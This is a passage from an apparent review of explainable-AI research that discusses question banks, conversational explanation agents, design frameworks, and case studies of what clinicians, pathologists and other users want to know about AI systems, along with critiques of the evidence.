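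Sivaprasad and colleagues added this theme to the bank's categories as a new code. The bank's "Others" group already contained a very similar question, about why a system does not use certain data or features, which was one of the late additions from the interviews. The topic mattered more to these patients than most of the nine main categories.

The researchers then surveyed 11 people with experience of IVF. Only one raised the model's accuracy unprompted, but eight chose questions about performance or data when given a list adapted from the bank. None asked about the model's reasoning unprompted, but six selected it from the list. The researchers suggest that lay users may have trouble putting such concerns into technical terms. That is plausible, but people may also select a question because it looks sensible, even if they would not otherwise have cared about it. The survey results are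 consistent with both explanations, and the same problem applies to any study that shows people the bank before asking what they want.

In the same survey, people who felt they understood the tool also tended to trust it (a correlation of 0.75), but the feeling of understanding was negatively correlated with their scores on comprehension questions (−0.4). This is only weak evidence, because the survey had 11 participants, most with a master's degree or a doctorate, but it deserves a larger study.

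### Answering the questions automatically

In *From Black Boxes to Conversations*, Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2022) used the bank as a specification for an agent they built to answer questions in conversation. They counted 73 questions in the bank, rather than the 49 that Sipos and colleagues counted, because they treated variants separately. For example, they counted asking whether predictions are accurate, precise or reliable as three questions.

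Users rarely phrase a question exactly as it appears in the bank, so Nguyen and colleagues used the language model GPT-3 to generate paraphrases. Seven people with computer science degrees rated how close each paraphrase was to the original, and the researchers kept the close ones. When a user types a question, the agent replaces the names of features and outcomes with placeholders, converts the sentence into numbers that represent its meaning, and finds the most probable match in the bank. It then runs the explanation method assigned to that question and puts the result into a sentence template. If no match reaches a probability of 0.5, it asks the user to rephrase.

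The agent's matching method was right 72% of the time over the whole bank and 85% on the questions that need an explanation method. Without the paraphrases, these figures fell to 55% and 67%. But the test questions came from the bank and GPT-3, so users' own questions could be considerably harder to match.

Only 23 of the 73 questions need an explanation method. The agent can answer the other 50, in principle, from documentation, by running the model again on changed inputs, or from outside knowledge about how people use the system. This supports the argument that facts about the model's reasoning are only part of what people want to know. But the 23 include the "why" questions that designers ranked highest, so their small number doesn't show that explanation methods matter little. *Explaining the Road Not Taken* (2021) compared the bank with research on explaining language-processing models.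 It also found questions that most of the studies could not answer, and some that could probably be answered with basic information about the system.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for methods that had public code and worked across several types of model and data. They found none for answering "What is the system's overall logic?" or for explaining why the system ignores a feature, the question the IVF patients asked.

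Even a correctly matched question can get a poor answer. In a sample conversation, a model predicts that a 39-year-old man earns $50,000 or less, and the user asks why it didn't predict more. The agent replies that his age is "too low" and his type of employment "not suitable". He would get the higher prediction if he were at least 66.3 years old and self-employed in an incorporated business. This is a proper counterfactual and answers a "why not" question from the bank, but it seems unlikely to help anyone. The user then asks what would happen if only the occupation changed, and learns that a job in tech support would also lead to the higher prediction. A careless reader could mistake this description of the model for career advice.

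Nguyen and colleagues left evaluating the agent with users to future work. When Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) presented a later version, they acknowledged that the first version provided a poor user experience because of its template answers and could not handle questions requiring outside knowledge.

*TalkToModel* (2022) describes another conversational system, whose developers translated the bank's questions into the system's commands. For instance, a question about overall logic becomes a request for the importance of each feature and the interactions between features. In a user study, medical workers generally preferred the conversation to a dashboard, while machine learning professionals were more divided. The translations show that the software can return something relevant to each question, but not that the answer would satisfy the person who asked.

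*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (2024) used the bank as the main framework for choosing what users could ask, added questions from other collections, and checked in a preliminary study that the final set was clear. Designers can still use the questions the way the IBM interviewers did. Bryan-Kinns (2026), in *Explainable AI Design Cards*, drew on the IBM study for a set of printed cards that help a team start from what its users need to know and design an interface that tells them.

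*Explanation Navigator* (2026) instead used the bank to help decide how to test people's understanding. Participants studied an AI system that scored credit applicants, and had to ask a conversational assistant at least five questions about each sample applicant. The researchers then took the assistant away and asked about new applicants. They asked whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the score, what single change would bring the score to 50, and whether a feature was the most important one for all applicants. The last question tests whether participants mistakenly assume that an explanation of one applicant's score describes the whole model.

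This is a much better measure of understanding than asking people whether they feel informed, but it works only for questions with a correct answer. The IBM designers' most common question about output was how to make the best use of it, and researchers couldn't mark an answer to that as correct without knowing the user's job.

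## Design methods tried out on real cases

A designer with the question bank still has to find out which questions matter for a particular product, choose techniques that can answer them, and turn the results into something people can use. Researchers have proposed several methods for this and tried some on real products. The inventors ran most of these trials themselves.

### From users' questions to an interface

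Liao and colleagues developed their question-driven process in workshops with 11 designers, data scientists and XAI researchers, then revised it after hearing from 10 more practitioners. The process has four steps. Designers collect questions from users, then group them and choose priorities. Designers and engineers then match each priority to a technique. Finally, they design an interface and test it against what users said they needed.

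In 2020 they tried the process with a team building a tool for a large hospital. The team had trained a neural network, mainly on Medicare insurance claims, to predict each patient's risk of an adverse event such as an unplanned hospitalization. Doctors and nurses would use the predictions to decide which patients needed more attention.

For the first step, the team interviewed nine doctors and research nurses, four from the company and five from the hospital. The interviewers first asked how these clinicians already assessed risk and what an AI system might do for them. They then asked what the clinicians would want to know about the system, why, and what a good answer would look like. The interviews produced 54 questions and 37 passages about the reasons behind them. One participant with long experience of AI asked 12 questions, while another asked only three.

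In the second step, researchers and designers sorted the questions using the bank's categories and gave priority to the four most common. In the third, designers and engineers chose an answer to each:

| What clinicians wanted to know | How many of the nine asked | What the team put in the interface |
|---|---|---|
| Why is this patient at risk? | 9 | A chart of the patient's risk factors and how much each contributed |
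| What could lower the risk? | 6 | Risk factors to eliminate |
| What data did the model learn from? | 5 | A pop-up with the data's source, size, demographics and gaps |
| Where does the model do badly? | 4 | A confidence level for each prediction |

The last answer doesn't quite fit the question, because clinicians had asked, for example, which groups of patients the model might handle worse. The engineers could have written general statements about this, but doubted that these would be reliable or very useful. A confidence level can warn a doctor about an uncertain prediction, but a model can also assign high confidence to a wrong prediction about a kind of patient that was rare in its training data.

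The second step also produced five requirements for the finished interface. It should help clinicians discover things about a patient they would otherwise miss, choose the next steps, decide whether a patient needs more of their time, judge whether a particular prediction is reliable, and feel more confident using the system. The last requirement is risky because an interface could meet it by making clinicians confident in a bad prediction.

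In the fourth step, the team checked its first design against the requirements and found that it failed the one about next steps. The design listed the features whose change would most reduce the predicted risk, but these included past emergency visits, which no doctor can undo. One participant had already pointed out the absurdity of "calling everyone born in July". Engineers then stopped the algorithm from suggesting features that nobody can change, and the team worked with healthcare experts to link the remaining ones to guidance. For example, "pneumonia risk" now came with information about the vaccine and a link to order it.

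This is the best evidence for the process, because it revealed a flaw in an explanation that was technically correct. The model has learned only which features tend to accompany hospitalization, so a change that lowers its score may not make the patient healthier. The links to medical guidance also help with this problem, because the guidance can supply separate evidence that an intervention works.

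The team found this flaw without involving users. Designers later showed the interface to the same clinicians, but Liao and colleagues left out the results and the final system because they were proprietary. Readers can't tell whether the clinicians understood the interface or made better decisions with it. Unlike most product teams, this one also included several XAI researchers. In the only other trial, on crime analytics, the team had completed only the first half of the process. Users in that trial configured their own models and also asked about configuration, which the question bank did not cover.

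Some practitioners said they would have trouble getting access to users. Liao and colleagues suggest that teams in this position pick the questions from the question bank that their users would probably ask. This is practical, but it brings back the reliance on developers' intuition that Miller complained about.

### Starting from the user's role

*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework that a team can use without collecting questions first. The team asks who needs the explanation, what to explain and how to deliver it. The person who needs it may be a developer, an operator such as a doctor, a validator such as an auditor, or a subject such as a patient. What to explain depends on whether the explanation should cover one case or the whole model, whether it should describe the model's behavior or its internals, and how much model access and computing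 power the team has. The team can deliver the explanation through numbers, pictures, text or interactive tools.

Their example is also a hospital risk score, which predicts readmission within 30 days for patients with chronic heart failure. The example is a thought experiment, so no clinicians took part. The user is a busy clinician who needs an explanation of one patient's score, and the hospital has little money for explanation tools. These constraints lead them to SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into a contribution from each feature.

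They had required the explanation to support "actionable interventions", but a clinician can't tell from a list of contributions what to do. Six of the nine clinicians the IBM team interviewed asked how to lower the risk. The framework's table matches methods like SHAP to developers and validators, and counterfactuals to operators, although Dhar and colleagues call these matches starting points. Comparing an imagined case with a real one is imperfect, but it suggests that asking people what they need works better than inferring it from their role.

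The framework is more useful for noticing whom a design leaves out. At each step, Dhar and colleagues ask whose needs the choice favors. Designing for the clinician may leave the patient with no explanation. A chart of each factor's contribution might also make earlier hospitalizations look like a neutral risk factor when they partly reflect poverty. These questions could have helped the IBM team, which interviewed no patients.

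### The sociotechnical gap

People may still not use a model even when every question they have about it is answered. *Charting the Sociotechnical Gap in Explainable AI* (Ehsan, Saha and colleagues, 2023) examines two expensive systems that had good accuracy figures and explanations but very few users. The paper takes the idea of a sociotechnical gap from Mark Ackerman, who in 2000 described the divide between what a system must support socially and what it can support technically. Software is rigid and people's needs keep changing, so nobody can close the gap for good, and the aim is to understand it well enough to choose where to act.

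The framework came mostly from work with a company given the pseudonym SalesCorp, which had spent $5 million on Kuro, a system that recommended prices to its salespeople. Kuro was 90% accurate, and it showed a confidence level and the three most important features for each price. Only 10% of the salespeople used it, and only 2% of those found it useful. The company brought in one of the researchers to find out why.

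The researchers held two workshops, each with 28 managers, engineers, data scientists and user researchers. In the first, participants listed 19 topics that might matter and reduced them to six "building blocks", three technical (data, model and explanations) and three social (trust, actionability and organizational values). In the second, they chose a few starter questions for each block. The researchers had brought their own questionnaires, but participants objected to more paperwork, so the group drew on documents that teams already used to describe data and models. The researchers later used the XAI question bank for the explanation block.

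The list of workshop participants includes no sellers, but the researchers also studied sellers' needs. Less experienced sellers saw Kuro as "godlike" and felt unable to disagree with it, so they avoided it altogether. Experienced sellers thought they knew better than Kuro. Overriding a price led to audits and escalations. Kuro was designed for one person working alone, so many sellers consulted teammates in person.

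As a simple first remedy, the researchers asked sellers to record in a shared spreadsheet what they did with borderline recommendations and why. Within a week the spreadsheet had over 400 entries, and the share of sellers using Kuro had risen to 42%. After the company built this information into Kuro, the share reached 87%.

The second source case was a prototype that analyzed Facebook data volunteered by mental health patients and showed the results to clinicians. The researchers drew on 13 interviews and focus groups with 13 participants. Clinicians doubted that posts reflected patients' actual lives, feared that patients would censor themselves, and worried about liability if they saw warning signs but could not act. Ehsan and colleagues only outlined possible improvements. They also described this case using the blocks from the SalesCorp workshops, so it contributed much less to the framework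 than the first case.

The researchers then applied the framework at SecureCorp, a cybersecurity company that had spent $10 million on a system called Atlas. Atlas appears to be the firewall tool that Ehsan recalled in *The Gradient*, though this account adds figures. It was reportedly 92% accurate, but fewer than 2% of the workforce used it. A researcher using the framework first gets a basic understanding of each block, then returns to the blocks when a discovery elsewhere changes that understanding, and finally makes recommendations. After shadowing 10 security analysts for two weeks, the researchers started with actionability.

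| Block | What the researchers found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Actionability | Analysts felt exposed and cut off from colleagues | Atlas showed how others had handled similar recommendations |
| Trust | Analysts did not understand the system and bore all the consequences of its mistakes | The researchers told them what they had learned about its data and limits |
| Data | Records of how the data had been prepared were poor, but yearly updates were possible | The new display included the date of the last update |
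| Model | It belonged to an outside vendor, and SecureCorp could not inspect it | SecureCorp renegotiated liability with the vendor |
| Explanations | A post-hoc method explained single recommendations without access to the model | Colleagues' decisions appeared beside the explanations |
| Values | The company held analysts liable for the AI's errors | Leaders changed policies and training |

Everyone knew that the company had fired one analyst, Julie, after she followed Atlas's mistaken advice to close some ports. Better feature lists would not have reassured her colleagues. After the researchers raised the issue, the company's leaders reduced the analysts' share of the liability. The framework is useful for finding problems like this, which an XAI engineer working only on the model would probably have missed.

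Engagement rose to 93% within a month of the changes and averaged 94% over the next four months. The project very likely contributed to such a large increase. But the company changed the interface, the liability terms and the training at about the same time, so nobody can tell which change mattered. The spreadsheet at SalesCorp is better evidence for a particular remedy, because usage rose before any engineering changes.

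Engagement is also a poor measure of success. If Atlas is 92% accurate, about 8 in 100 recommendations are wrong, and more users could mean more people following the wrong ones too. Ehsan and colleagues write that analysts' trust became appropriately calibrated, but they give no figures on whether analysts accepted the good recommendations and rejected the bad ones, or on whether Kuro's users set better prices.

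The researchers also ran a two-day workshop to ask 23 SecureCorp employees whether the framework had helped. Participants said it had revealed blind spots and improved relations between departments, and several engineers said they had previously equated explainability with algorithmic transparency. Participants also complained that nobody knew who was responsible for each block and that getting teams to commit at the start was hard. Most participants were engineers, managers or user researchers. None was a security analyst, so the workshop provides little evidence about whether the framework served the people Atlas was for.

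### Anticipating mismatches

At SalesCorp and SecureCorp, the researchers arrived after the systems had failed to attract users. In *Seamful XAI*, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2022) wanted teams to look for problems before launch. They define a seam as a mismatch between the assumptions behind an AI system and the setting where people use it. The idea comes from ubiquitous computing, the study of computers embedded in everyday surroundings. A standard example from that field is a map of the weak spots in a building's WiFi, which people can use to choose where to sit.

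In their main example, an AI system rejects a loan application from Ahmed, a very good customer. Nadia, the loan officer, sees nothing odd in the list of features behind the decision. Ahmed has four active loans. The system was last updated in 2020, when applicants could have at most three, but the regulations have allowed five since 2021. If Nadia knew about the mismatch, she could ask for a manual review.

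The design process has three stages. For Nadia's bank, they might go as follows:

1. The team imagines a breakdown, such as the system rejecting good customers.
2. It works back to possible seams by asking what would make this happen, at what point in the system's life it would arise, and how reality might differ from what the designers expected. Here, designers expect the system to follow current rules, but the rules may change between updates.
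3. It decides which seams to show or hide, according to what users could do with the information. Nadia should see this one because it lets her contest the rejection. A mismatch that affects only loans she never handles would be a distraction.

Ehsan and Riedl consider the last stage the main difference from other responsible AI methods, most of which stop at identifying gaps. This stage also keeps teams from being overwhelmed by a long list of hypothetical risks.

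If a bank knows about the outdated rule and can fix it quickly, it should correct the system, because showing the rule to Nadia gives her extra work and leaves Ahmed dependent on her noticing it. A warning makes more sense when the bank must wait for a vendor, or when the designers know that rules will change but not how. It also requires a person with the power to intervene. Ehsan and colleagues limit their method to systems that advise people, so it offers little to an applicant whom a fully automated system turns down.

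In a study of the process, 43 AI practitioners and end users worked through scenarios based on real uses. The researchers found that it helped participants foresee harms, identify the seams behind them, locate those seams in the system's lifecycle, and work out how users could benefit from knowing about them. This is good evidence that people can carry out the exercise, but it doesn't show whether they found the right seams, because the scenarios had no later failures to compare with their lists. A team could check this by doing the exercise before a launch and comparing its list with the problems users later reported.

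Other researchers have taken an interest in the general idea. *Sensible AI* (2022) argued that effortless interfaces encourage people to accept outputs without much thought, and suggested showing a doctor similar cases that had received different diagnoses. *PatchLens* (2026) adapts tools for studying a neural network's internal computations for use by non-experts. It discusses the definition of a seam and notes that work on AI has so far applied the concept to deployment rather than to the inside of the model. Neither paper independently tests the three-stage process.

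### Choosing what to test

These trials did not compare the question-driven process or the gap framework with a product team's ordinary way of working. Designers who spend weeks interviewing clinicians or analysts would probably improve a product with any reasonable method. In a fair trial, several teams would have the same model, users and budget, but only some would follow the new process. Researchers would then compare the decisions people made using each team's finished interface.

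A common test of AI explanations asks people to predict a model's output from its explanation, but Buçinca and colleagues found that success on such tests is a poor predictor of success on real tasks. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposes choosing tests to fit the "usage context", meaning what someone wants an explanation for. It lists six contexts: improving a model, assessing what it can do, making decisions with its advice, adapting or controlling it, learning about a subject, and auditing.

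They surveyed 35 XAI experts and 32 crowd workers, most of whom knew little or nothing about XAI. Each expert considered one of five applications, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, while all the crowd workers considered an investment adviser. Participants rated the importance of 12 criteria in each context, except that the crowd workers skipped model improvement. These are some of the combined averages, on a five-point scale:

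| Criterion | Assessing what the AI can do | Making decisions | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the model | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Covers everything the model uses | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Easy to understand | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Shows the AI's uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |

An explanation that leaves out minor factors might therefore suit a doctor but not an auditor. Participants also valued openness about an explanation's own limits, which came second overall, just behind faithfulness. Liao and colleagues know of no established method for measuring how well an explanation conveys uncertainty, but they suggest asking people to judge from the explanation whether a prediction is uncertain. The hospital team could have tried this with its clinicians, who had asked for help judging whether a prediction was reliable.

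The survey records what people think they would need, since nobody used an explanation to do any of these jobs. The experts' ratings varied significantly with the context but not with the application, which might suggest that the same tests could work for both hospitals and banks. But there were 35 experts across five applications, or about seven for each, so the survey could easily have missed real differences between the applications.

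## What domain experts ask before they rely on an AI system

Liao and colleagues surveyed XAI experts and crowd workers, who had to imagine using an explanation. Other researchers have interviewed domain experts, such as pathologists and intensive-care doctors, who know the work an AI system is meant to help with but usually have no training in AI. Medical AI depends heavily on these experts. According to UroToday's *Prostate Cancer Diagnostics in the AI Age*, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved 1,451 AI-enabled devices by December 2025, and their makers intended only three to work autonomously.

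In *Hello AI*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists about an AI assistant for diagnosing prostate cancer. Pathologists examine biopsy tissue and assign any cancer they find to a grade group from 1 (least aggressive) to 5 (most aggressive). Grading is difficult, and they often disagree. The researchers interviewed them before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions. This was sensible because people can only guess what they will need from a tool they have never seen, and after watching it make a strange mistake they may focus mostly on that mistake.

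### What the pathologists wanted to know

Most of the pathologists' questions were about the assistant in general, and they wanted answers before they started work. *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by the same team, sorts these needs into four classes.

The pathologists asked about the assistant's strengths and limitations, including how it handled cases that people find hard, such as biopsies with crushed tissue. They also asked what information it used. A pathologist who knows that the assistant uses only the slide won't assume that its output already reflects the patient's history.

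They also wanted to know the assistant's "medical point-of-view", which covers who labeled its training data and whether it tends to grade cancers high or low.

The last class was the design objective, or what the developers had optimized the assistant for. They might have designed it to work alone, to work with a pathologist, or to compensate for common human mistakes. They also have to decide how readily it should raise an alarm. *AI is Not Here to Replace You*, published by Paige, which sells pathology software, explains that the company's tools need a cutoff at which they treat tissue as suspicious. A low cutoff catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. Explaining a single prediction would not reveal why the developers chose a particular cutoff.

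A hospital needs to know what adopting a tool would involve. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) consulted experts about Paige Prostate, an AI tool for pathologists. In NICE's *Expert comments*, all of them wanted pathologists to be trained in how to use it, and especially in its limitations. One suggested brief training for the urologists, oncologists and nurses who pass results on to patients. Another wanted prospective studies and audits, because the existing studies were retrospective. The experts also mentioned business cases, which groups of hospitals were using to fund digital pathology. A laboratory that still works only with glass slides would need scanners before it could use the software.

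### Asking a colleague

The pathologists compared these questions to what they learn about colleagues whom they ask for a second opinion. They get to know a colleague's standards and how well these fit their own habits. A pathologist in *Improving Workflow Integration with xPath* (2020), a study of another diagnostic system, remarked that colleagues may have different thresholds for counting evidence as positive. A colleague's opinion that a cancer belongs in group 2 is much weaker evidence against group 1 if she tends to grade high than if she tends to grade low. It matters who labeled a network's training data because the network can learn the labelers' threshold.

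The reasons for a single prediction serve a different purpose. If the assistant highlights several glands and suggests group 2, the pathologist can look at those glands and decide whether she agrees. But if the assistant consistently grades borderline glands too high, its reasons may look acceptable every time, because borderline glands could reasonably be graded higher or lower. She might notice the pattern only after many cases. Even if she knows about the pattern, she can't tell from it whether the assistant has mistaken damaged tissue for a tumor on a particular slide. She needs general information about the assistant before she starts, and its specific reasons when they disagree.

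Comparing an AI system to a colleague can also mislead. Cai and colleagues found that their model sometimes split a single gland in two and labeled only one half cancerous, which no pathologist would do. If a colleague handles difficult slides well, it is reasonable to trust her with easy ones, but that inference is much less safe with a neural network. An introduction to an AI system therefore has to cover mistakes that nobody would think to ask a person about.

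### Experts in other settings

Clinicians who have to act quickly care more about the reasons for a single prediction. For *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive-care clinicians imagined an unexpected alarm warning that a patient might be minutes from cardiac arrest. The emergency clinicians imagined a system that ranked a generally well-looking patient as high risk.

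Like the pathologists, these clinicians wanted to know where the model might fall short, for example because it lacked part of a patient's history. They would accept lower accuracy if they understood why the model performed poorly. But they all considered it essential to know which factors a prediction was based on, so that they could decide whether to order tests, return to the bedside or intervene. They also wanted to know how certain the model was and, in intensive care, what change in the patient had led to the prediction.

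The difference makes sense because a pathologist can inspect the slide herself, whereas an intensive-care doctor gets a risk score based on a stream of measurements and has very little time to work out which ones matter. The interview questions may also have contributed, since the researchers asked directly whether seeing the top measurements driving a prediction would be useful.

The clinicians turned down some kinds of explanation. They thought that seeing similar patients could help with a diagnosis, but not under the time pressure of intensive care or an emergency department. It is also unclear what "similar" should mean, since two patients can reach the same outcome in very different ways. Tonekaboni and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals would also be a burden in intensive care. They added that an explanation should leave out even an important feature, such as age, if it would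 not change what the clinician does next.

The clinicians saw explanations mainly as a way to justify their decisions to patients and colleagues. This is a legitimate need, but it differs from checking whether the model is right. A persuasive list of risk factors could help a doctor defend her response to a false alarm just as well as her response to a real one. The study was a small pilot, and most interviewees already knew about clinical AI or took part in research on it.

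For *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue* (2022), Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues interviewed 26 people for half an hour each: 14 doctors who also did research, and 12 policy researchers who studied models for financial decisions such as loan approvals. All of them already used methods such as LIME and usually focused on the five to eight most important features. They were therefore describing what they wanted from better tools, whereas the pathologists were being introduced to a new one.

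Their main complaint, shared by 25 of the 26, was that they could not ask follow-up questions about an explanation in conversation. Another 24 of the 26 responses concerned not knowing how accurate the explanation was. Few of them could have checked this faithfulness for themselves, since 11 understood the technical details of LIME and none understood the inner workings of any other explanation method. Many also wanted explanations that covered a subgroup. In an example dialogue the researchers invented, a user asks why a model rates certain women over 65 as being at high risk of lung cancer. The system cites smoking and living in a large city. When the user finds the second factor surprising, the system reports that changing it can reverse the prediction for 4 of the 15 women.

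Lakkaraju and colleagues' interviewees also imagined treating the model as a colleague, but they wanted one they could question about a decision, whereas the pathologists had in mind one whose habits they already knew. The proposed system would put the output of a post-hoc explanation method into words, so its answers could be no more faithful than that method. The interviewees seem to have been aware of this problem, since 24 of them wanted the system to state how accurate its explanations were.

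The policy researchers provide some evidence from outside medicine, but the study combines the counts for all 26 people, so we can't tell from it whether loans raise different questions from diagnoses. Like the pathologists, the art historians who tried the AI image search tool asked about its data and functions, though they were already using it.

Evidence on generative tools, which write text instead of choosing from a fixed set of outputs, is weaker. In a Scale Labs survey of clinicians in fields including surgery, radiology and emergency medicine, 83% thought an uncaught AI hallucination, a false statement presented as fact, could directly harm a patient in their field. The company concluded that medical AI should cite its sources, flag uncertainty and give reasoning that clinicians can check efficiently. However, the 83% figure measures concern about harm, and clinicians who share that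 concern may disagree about what information would help.

The pathologists' questions probably still apply to chatbots, but a single introduction before use can no longer answer all of them. A grading assistant has one task, so its developers can test it on that task and report the results once. A clinician might use a chatbot to draft a letter and then to check a drug dose. The chatbot's strengths and sources may differ between the two tasks, so some of the information has to come with each answer.

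### Writing an introduction

Cai and colleagues had to answer the pathologists' questions themselves when they prepared onboarding materials, the information and training users receive before using a system. They found they lacked many of the answers.

Standard performance figures did not help the pathologists decide when to rely on the assistant, partly because they did not know how their own accuracy compared with the assistant's on different types of case. Accuracy figures also start from a cancer's correct grade, but a pathologist has only her first impression. If she thinks a cancer belongs in group 2, she wants to know how likely she is to be wrong.

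An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose 100 biopsies belong in group 1 and 100 in group 2. A pathologist grades 30 of the group 1 biopsies too high and 10 of the group 2 biopsies too low. The assistant gets 10 wrong in each group, so it is 90% accurate, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers. The two kinds of disagreement would then work out, on average, as follows:

| Pathologist | Assistant | Assistant is right | Pathologist is right | Chance that the assistant is right |
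|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 2 | Group 1 | 27 | 9 | 75% |
| Group 1 | Group 2 | 9 | 7 | 56% |

She should reconsider carefully when the assistant suggests the lower grade, but when it suggests the higher one, it is right only slightly more than half the time. She could not learn this from the assistant's overall accuracy.

The researchers had found a similar pattern in practice. Their assistant was good at distinguishing groups 1 and 2, and could help pathologists avoid grading group 1 cancers too high. They therefore advised pathologists who are unsure between the two groups to consider the assistant's suggestion carefully if it is group 1.

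Answering other questions required new work. The team could not report how well the model did on crushed tissue, because nobody had labeled which slides contained it. They added labels for such cases later, mainly to improve the model. The engineers who had built different parts of the model each knew about some of its odd mistakes. When the researchers tried their questions on another team, an engineer described a model's inputs as "images and metadata". The answers became much more useful when the researchers asked what information a doctor would normally consider that the model did not receive.

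Some questions also led the team to change the model. Pathologists objected much more to missed tumors than to false alarms, because they could review an alarm but might never notice a tumor the assistant had missed. The developers adjusted the model to miss fewer tumors, which was a much better response than explaining the old balance of errors more clearly would have been.

Here is what an introduction sheet might look like for an imaginary prostate biopsy assistant:

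| Line on the sheet | Need it meets |
|---|---|
| "The assistant marks possible cancer and suggests a grade group. You make the diagnosis." | Design objective |
| "We set it to avoid missing tumors, so expect some false alarms." | Design objective |
| "It uses only the slide image. It has no access to the patient's history or earlier biopsies." | Information it uses |
| "Twenty-seven pathologists labeled the 2,115 training slides, and senior pathologists reviewed their work." | Diagnostic leaning: source of its standards |
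| "When it disagrees with specialists, it usually gives the lower grade." | Diagnostic leaning: direction |
| "In a test on 150 slides, it found all 109 with cancer and wrongly flagged 3 of the 41 without. It could still miss a few cancers in every hundred." | Strengths and limits |
| "It is less reliable on crushed tissue. Grade those areas yourself." | Limits |
| "It matches visual patterns and may mark half a gland as cancer." | Limits: mistakes no colleague would make |
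| "If you are unsure between groups 1 and 2 and it suggests 1, look again before choosing 2." | Strengths compared with the pathologist's own |
| "You will need scanned slides and an hour of training. We will audit the results after three months." | Adoption |

The training and test figures come from *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, an evaluation of a real system. The advice on groups 1 and 2 and the warning about glands are adapted from Cai and colleagues, and the other details are invented. All the figures in a real sheet would need to come from the same tool.

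The warning about missed cancers matters because a perfect score can encourage pathologists to stop checking slides the assistant labels benign. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of finding all 109 cancers is $(1-p)^{109}$. That chance is still 5% when $p$ is about 2.7%, so the test can't rule out a miss rate of almost 3%. The rate could also be higher at a hospital whose slides look different from those in the test.

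None of these lines explains an individual grade. The assistant's markings on the slide have to help with that, case by case.

### Whether the information improves judgment

*Evaluation of the Use of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Pathologist Assessment* (Steiner, Nagpal and colleagues, 2020) tested the Google assistant with 20 pathologists and 240 biopsies. With its help, the pathologists agreed more often with specialists, worked faster and felt more confident. But the pathologists received the onboarding materials as part of the study, so the results can't show how much the materials contributed.

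Cai and colleagues looked for an effect afterward. Seventeen of the pathologists completed a final round of feedback. Nine brought up the advice about groups 1 and 2 and eight did not, even though the researchers had sent out a short summary of the materials every week. The two groups' average grading accuracy was:

| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled the advice | 71% | 78% |
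| Did not recall it | 69% | 72% |

Pathologists who recalled the advice gained seven points from the assistant, while the others gained three. Several also described reconsidering a higher grade when the assistant chose group 1, as the advice was meant to encourage. This is encouraging, but the researchers acknowledge that they made the comparison after the fact and can't conclude that the advice caused the improvement. More attentive pathologists may have both remembered the advice and used the assistant better. Others may have remembered it because it had already helped them. The researchers also tested the scores separately and did not report whether the difference in gains was statistically significant.

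Other information may have affected the pathologists' trust in the model more than their judgment of it. Many valued knowing that specialists had provided the correct grades used to test the model, and one said they might otherwise have been more likely to ignore it. Being less likely to ignore the model would help when it was right and hurt when it was wrong, and the pathologists' feedback doesn't distinguish between these cases.

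Experts can also ask for information that does not end up helping them, as the pathologists did with performance figures. The Toronto clinicians expected to keep using a tool only if it was repeatedly right about their own patients. If they are correct about this, an introduction to the tool may influence them most in the first few weeks, before they have much experience with it.

Several years later, researchers were still working out how to introduce these systems. For *Improving Health Professionals' Onboarding with AI and XAI*, Lee, Choo and Thilarajah (2024) interviewed 12 health professionals and four students because they thought the field still knew too little about how to present AI to people without technical backgrounds. Community Jameel's *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant* describes an MIT system that trains radiologists to recognize when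 to work with an AI's advice. David Sontag, one of the researchers, suggests that doctors may eventually have to complete similar training before using AI to make treatment decisions. To find out whether such training works, researchers would need to give it to some doctors and not others, then compare the two groups' scores on cases where the AI is right and, separately, on cases where it is wrong.

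## How explanation needs differ between roles

Pathologists and intensive-care doctors wanted different things from an AI system, so one explanation designed for "clinicians" would not have met one group's needs. Roles are still a convenient starting point because a design team knows them before it meets the people in them.

### Explanations inside organizations

A person's role strongly affects whether they see an explanation at all. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 20 data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanation tools, and about 30 people from some 20 organizations who described how explanations worked in practice. Engineers were the most common readers, and they used explanations to check that a model relied on sensible features and to track down its mistakes. Of the eight deployed uses the researchers list,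 five served engineers, the other three served loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators, and none served the people the models made decisions about.

One organization helped financial institutions explain their credit-risk models by calculating how much each feature contributed to a decision. Risk analysts reviewed these figures before a model's launch, and loan officers could see them afterward. Customer support staff could also use them to tell a customer, for instance, that age accounted for 55% of a decision, though the customer might then reasonably ask why the bank was counting her age. The organization did not yet show the explanations to customers directly but hoped to.

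Interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations in-house. Some explanations reflected chance correlations that made no sense to experts, and some methods were too slow to run while a customer waited. An insurer had hoped to show customers which earlier drivers had most affected their premiums. But the method kept picking out extreme cases that affected everyone's premium, so the results had little to do with drivers like the customer.

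These reasons concern what the tools could do, so the study doesn't show that customers wanted explanations less than engineers did. The sample also leaned toward engineering, since about half of the 30 people were research scientists or engineers. Most of the organizations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI.

In *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, for an average of 52 minutes each, and sorted the people involved with a model into three roles. Builders develop the model. Breakers, such as doctors, product managers and auditors, check it against what they know about the subject, the business or the law. Consumers use its output. One person can hold several roles, as did an interviewee who was a medical doctor working as a data scientist.

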